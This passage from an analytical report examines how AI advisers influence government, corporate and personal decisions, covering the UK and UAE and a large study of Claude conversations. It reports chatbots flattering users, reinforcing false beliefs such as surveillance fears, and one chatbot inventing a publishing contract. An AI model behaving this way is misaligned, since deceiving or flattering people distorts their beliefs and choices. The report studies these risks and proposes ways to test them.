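The option test and the disagreement test have each had at least a partial trial with AI advisers, but the informed-principal test has not. The book experiment was not such a test. Readers could change their minds after the researchers named the sponsored books, but they had learned about the adviser's motive and nothing more about the books. An informed reader would have read all five books shown on the screen or consulted a reviewer with nothing to sell.

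The experiment on number rules comes closer to the informed-principal test, since it compared people who saw the chatbot's examples with people who saw unbiased ones. But it measured whether people found the right answer, while the test concerns what they would want. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. That fits the idea that knowledge protects people, but the researchers did not assign knowledge at random.

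Trials of patient decision aids offer a model. A researcher could give half the participants an independent guide to a decision, send everyone to the same biased AI adviser, and measure how much less the adviser swayed the informed half. This would be fairly easy for mortgages or medicines, where independent specialists largely agree on what a good guide should contain. It would be harder for the mayor's budget, because anyone who knows enough about city finances to write the guide probably has an opinion about how much the police should get.

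## AI advice in use in governments and firms

Researchers have so far mostly observed ordinary users, rather than ministers or boards, to learn how often AI advice changes real decisions. The evidence on governments and firms consists largely of official announcements and journalists' interviews, which are better at showing where AI enters a decision than whether the decision changed. How much influence an AI can have also depends on whether it summarises, proposes options, drafts or serves as a named adviser.

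### Summaries

British officials use an AI tool called Consult to analyse responses to public consultations. The technology news site Tech.eu reported in June 2026 that, according to the government, Consult had sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. Ministers do not read such responses one by one. The tool takes over from people who sorted them and selected the main points for ministers.

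AI now summarises ministers' briefings, according to *The silent coup*, a report in the New Statesman magazine (Dunn, 2026). Officials have already left things out of the briefing, and the software then leaves out more. If a cheaper way of resurfacing roads is on page nine and the summary omits it, officials can truthfully say that they included it, but a minister who reads only the summary never learns of it. Dunn interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of them anonymously. Their accounts are good evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

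### Options and analysis

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on. Both requests let the software draw up the options. Kyle could probably judge a list of podcasts, but he would have been less likely to notice an option missing from advice on a policy he knew less about.

His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts, according to a freedom-of-information response reported by Tech.eu. Both use AI privately. A government spokesperson said that ministers were focused on steering the work and "making the final decisions", which describes their formal authority. The spokesperson also said that the government was using a range of AI tools to support the work ministers direct, so a minister who never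 opens a chatbot may still read papers that officials prepared with one.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority works by forming the set of options that decision-makers choose from. When software turns a family's need into a predicted cost, or an applicant's merit into a score, it helps determine which options look realistic to everyone who handles the case later. Ji also thinks debates about human oversight focus too much on the judge or doctor who uses the system and too little on the person whose case it is.

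The British government's most important reported use of AI analysis was in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. According to Dunn, officials used AI to analyse the departments' bids, and he concludes that software made abroad now helps decide how much Britain spends on housing, schools and hospitals. However, the use he reports does not establish how much the analysis affected the budgets. Officials may have used the software only to check sums, or they may have used it to rank the bids and followed the ranking closely. To tell which, a researcher would need the Treasury's provisional figures from before the analysis, the analysis itself and the final allocations.

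The ministers' answer about chatbots may already be out of date. In July 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce to lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. Narayan was to head the taskforce and attend Cabinet. He said that AI was "now at the UK Cabinet's table", meaning the minister responsible for AI, not an AI system.

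### Drafts

On 20 April 2025 a British official emailed colleagues a newspaper story about the United Arab Emirates' plan to be the first country to use AI to write laws. One colleague told Dunn that they had been tempted to reply, "We got there first". An act of parliament already contained text from a language model, and the officials decided not to make this public. According to Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the first law written entirely by AI dates from 2023, in Brazil, and by the end of 2024, 20 per cent of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI and another 40 per cent were considering it.

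A draft can settle questions nobody thought to ask, such as how long people have to appeal or who must prove what. Legislators can read every word of it, which protects them more than a summary would, but they may not notice a deadline that looks normal. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, people's opinions moved towards the software's suggestions, so a member of parliament who drafts a speech with a chatbot may come to believe more of it than she did at the start. Narayan has urged MPs to stop writing speeches this way.

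Drafting tools can also weaken human advisers. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, officials have power over a minister because it is hard for her to produce her own alternative. A chatbot that drafts one in a minute removes part of that difficulty, although someone must still estimate what the plan would cost and check that it is legal. Schneier and Sanders make a related argument that a legislator who turns his principles into a bill with a trustworthy AI tool under his exclusive control may be preferable to one who relies on lobbyists.

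Judges have also begun to consult AI, and they may have no duty to disclose it. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, used it for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. His use is public, but a judge who consults a chatbot privately may leave no record to study.

### Named advisers in cabinets and on boards

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving AI an official advisory role. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an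 advisory member of these boards.

The government then reorganised the council itself, which in April 2026 became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. The council reviews policies and legislation from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the cabinet. The change is part of a plan to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

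On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet, and base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". They also follow up on decisions 24 hours a day. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject. It is not clear whether this is the National Artificial Intelligence System under another name or a second system.

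Several features of the design could give the system, or whoever controls it, a good deal of influence. The people who approve the list of sources decide what evidence the 32 advisers can use. Linking each topic to past cabinet decisions may favour proposals that resemble them. An adviser that monitors a policy it recommended is judging its own advice, which a minister would probably not let a consultant do alone.

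At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, "within a governed framework". The AI is still an adviser if the system only helps officials word and publish what ministers have agreed, but not if it can settle routine matters between meetings, because ministers would then have delegated part of the decision. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), participants in a national training programme say that the system will not replace ministers' judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also calls for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. The UAE unveiled another platform for government services, FedAI, on 25 November, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

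All of these accounts come from the government, its news agency or newspaper reports of its announcements. They establish what the cabinet approved and what officials hope for. To show that the system influences ministers, the government would have to publish cases in which it recommended one thing and ministers had been inclined to do another.

In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI system a place on its board as an observer without a vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave its AI system a vote in 2025. The observer is an adviser, but the voting member has some formal authority, even if it always votes with the majority. Its vote may still matter less than its analysis. One vote decides only a tied or nearly tied question, while an analysis that every director reads could affect all of them.

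Large investors are using AI to replace human advice on how to vote at company meetings. In January 2026 the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase told staff that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for American companies and rely on an in-house AI tool. If more funds follow JPMorgan, boards that used to adapt their pay plans to proxy advisers' guidelines will have to study each fund's policy, and no single adviser's opposition will move as many votes. Influence over votes would be less spread out if the funds built their tools on the same model.

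### What people do with a chatbot's advice

The largest study of AI advice in ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave a person "disempowered", meaning that her beliefs might become inaccurate, her value judgements might no longer be her own, or her actions might stop matching her values.

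Nobody can read a person's values from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and also explains her illness to her. The doctor could easily mislead her, which in Lukes's terms is a capacity he may never exercise. Delegating to a chatbot counted as potential only where values were at stake, so asking it to decide whether to leave a husband might count, but asking for help with a spreadsheet did not.

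To protect privacy, software rather than people classified the conversations. A small model first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on each kind of harm. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

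Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but in under 1 per cent of those on software, which made up around 40 per cent of use. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the rate among people who seek personal advice from a chatbot.

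Most often the chatbot endorsed what the user already thought, and it seldom invented facts. In some of the worst conversations it treated everyday events as proof that the user was under surveillance, and the user based further suspicions on each reply. When people let the chatbot decide how they should act, they usually asked for a complete script, such as a message to a partner, and seemed to use it unchanged. People seldom pushed back, though they objected more often to what the chatbot told them to do than to its moral judgments.

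The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), and that users had acted in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot came back to say that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no evidence that any user's value judgements had changed in a way foreign to her.

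This last result is hard to interpret because the method detects a changed value only if the person notices it, regrets it and says so in the same conversation. It misses people whose values shift without their noticing, the case Lukes thought most important. Even among users whose beliefs were affected, most went on believing what the chatbot had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues therefore say their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

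The paper lists other limits. Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots, and other models may behave differently. The study looked at single conversations, so it could not follow anyone over time. The classifiers made mistakes, and the summaries of groups of conversations were not always accurate. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. Outsiders cannot examine the same conversations, although the team published its prompts so that others can run the method on other chatbots.

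In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with the moderate or severe potential that worried the researchers received a larger share of approving ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against her own values, presumably because she had already realized it. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of person who rates them may have changed over the year.

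A company that trained its chatbot on approval alone might therefore reward this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this risk with a preference model, software that scores answers during training. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the behaviour. Choosing the answer that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

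The study provides little evidence about ministries and firms, because it covered personal accounts and looked for distress, deference and distorted beliefs. If an official asked an AI to summarise a roads report and the summary left out the cheaper method, the exchange would appear in these data, if at all, as one with a satisfied user and no sign of harm.

### Testing a summarising tool

The water review shows how this less visible kind of influence could be measured. Suppose a tool sorts the 50,000 responses into themes and reports how many people raised each one, and a minister reads a two-page summary before deciding what to do about the water companies.

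The disagreement test hardly applies to her, because the summary recommends nothing that she could reject. It does apply to the officials who check how the tool sorted the responses. Their log of corrections shows how often they overruled it, but a low rate, such as one label in a hundred, could mean either that the tool was accurate or that the officials had stopped paying attention. A department could find out by planting 100 wrongly sorted responses in the pile and counting how many the officials corrected. If they caught only 10, they would mostly be deferring to the tool.

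The option test suits the tool best. The department could run the same responses again with a different model, or with a list of themes that someone else had written, and see whether the summary changed. People could also sort a random sample by hand. If 2,000 respondents, or 4 per cent, wanted public ownership, a sample of 500 should contain about 20 of them, so it would be easy to notice if the tool had put nearly all of these responses under a vague heading such as "governance". Rare points are harder to check. A point that only 100 people raised could be the one engineering objection that matters, yet it has more than one chance in three of not appearing in the sample.

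A different summary might still have led to the same decision. The minister can decide only once, so to test this the department would have to give the two versions to similar groups of officials and compare what they recommend. She could also write down her provisional view before reading the summary, as the mayors did in the budget experiment. The department would need to keep the original responses, the exact version of the model, its instructions, the list of themes with every edit, and the summary as it reached her.

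The informed-principal test requires someone who knows what all the respondents said. Reading the responses at a minute each would take one person about 21 working weeks, and by the end she would be relying on her own memory and notes, which are also a summary. If 50 officials shared the reading, each would have to tell the others what was in his part. The practical substitute is to compare officials who have read a few hundred randomly chosen responses with officials who have read only the tool's report. None of these tests would reveal that the consultation had asked the wrong questions, because people chose the questions before the tool received any responses.

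### One adviser for many principals

Human advisers usually work for few principals, and different advisers make different mistakes. Weber's councils of experts depended on this. In the United Arab Emirates, the Cabinet AI Advisor is meant to work for both the cabinet and the ministerial council that reviews proposals before the cabinet sees them. If a department has used the same model to write its proposal, ministers may see three favourable opinions that give them little more evidence than one would. Suppose a reviewer misses one flawed proposal in 20. Three reviewers who made independent mistakes would all miss the same flawed proposal once in 8,000 times, while three copies of one system with the same instructions might all miss it nearly once in 20.

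If the 32 specialised advisers run on one model with different instructions, they may disagree about emphasis but still share the same gaps in information. Officials with a common "departmental view" have this weakness too, but a minister can consult another ministry, which helps less if that ministry uses the same AI system.

Proxy advisers also have many principals, but they publish their guidelines, so companies and critics can dispute them. A language model also has leanings that nobody wrote, and even its developer has to test it to find them.

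Scale makes such testing possible. Sharma and colleagues could measure a problem that appeared in fewer than one in 5,000 conversations because one system had held them all. Nobody could measure such a rare problem in the advice of Britain's family doctors. A developer that finds a fault can correct it for everyone at once, but an update can just as easily introduce one for everyone.

If the right records exist, researchers can also rerun an AI system with one input changed, such as an instruction, and count how often its recommendation differs over a thousand runs. A single pair of runs would prove little, because these systems can answer the same question differently each time. The method also fails once the developer has withdrawn the model, and it doesn't show how the minister who read the advice would have responded to a different recommendation.

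Users can sometimes produce a full record of the advice themselves, which few people misled by a human adviser could do. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, whose chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It sent him to a meeting where nobody else turned up. He printed more than 500 pages of the exchange and took them by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou.

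### Whose power it is

If an AI system changes a minister's decision, the power could belong to the system, to the company that built it or to the office that set it up.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is among the works that attribute this power to the AI system itself. It argues that some advanced systems are now "de facto centers of power" because they structure people's preferences, constrain their choices and distribute resources with little human involvement. It does not claim that these systems are conscious or are persons, but it argues that governments should treat them as a fourth kind of actor, beside people, states and companies. Its examples include software that determines loan approvals and executes trades. Like the examples of "pre-emptive power", these are mostly decisions that someone has delegated, so they do less to show that a system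 which only advises has power of its own.

If software that advises a minister exercises power over her, it must differ from a form that always offered her three levels of road spending, since the form also constrained her and nobody would call it an actor. A system that adapts its arguments to the listener does more than a form can, but it is still doubtful that a model meets Lukes's standard for exercising power. Its developer and the office that uses it plainly do, since they could have acted differently and could have checked the effects.

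Dunn argues that the power lies with developers. He points out that the models underlying British government software come from the United States and China, and calls this a matter of sovereignty. His interviews show dependence, but he reports no decision that a model's answers swayed in its developer's interest. His best evidence is of an older kind of influence. In November 2024 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind, told the cabinet that AI could make government faster and more productive. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, recalled that such presentations convinced ministers that AI could "deliver". The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had been talking to Hassabis in private and told his colleagues to be optimistic, so he may have invited an adviser he already agreed with.

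Schneier and Sanders take a third view, that AI enhances the power of whoever uses it. Their main example is an American programme that pays contractors to use AI to reject requests for "wasteful" medical treatment quickly. The government chose that aim, and they note that the same software could instead speed up approvals. They still worry about developers, and would not want one company's product to dominate the courts. The French government avoided some dependence on outside developers by producing its own model to help parliament consider amendments.

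Dunn's evidence also fits their view. One adviser who had pressed for AI told him of feeling "reasonably confident that we would get a good outcome" from the Spending Review, which gave AI £2 billion while requiring departments to make cuts. "We" meant AI's supporters inside the government. They gained influence over their colleagues, and nothing in the account suggests that the software favoured them.

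An experiment could divide the credit in a particular case by changing the model and the instructions separately. Suppose an AI system scores the housing ministry's bid for money out of 100, with these invented results:

| | Treasury's instructions | Housing ministry's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model from company A | 60 | 85 |
| Model from company B | 64 | 89 |

Changing the instructions moves the score by 25 points and changing the model moves it by 4, so on these figures the office that writes the instructions has most of the control over the score. The experiments with opposite instructions suggest that real results might often look like this, since the chatbots argued for whichever side or product the researchers chose.

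However, the table cannot reveal a bias that both models share, just as comparing Canadian advisers could not show the effect of a fund they all recommended. If both companies trained their models on similar text, both models might undervalue social housing by 20 points. The test also covers only the current versions of the models. Company A could change the scores in every ministry with its next update without telling the Treasury, which would find out only if it had kept the old bids and scored them again.
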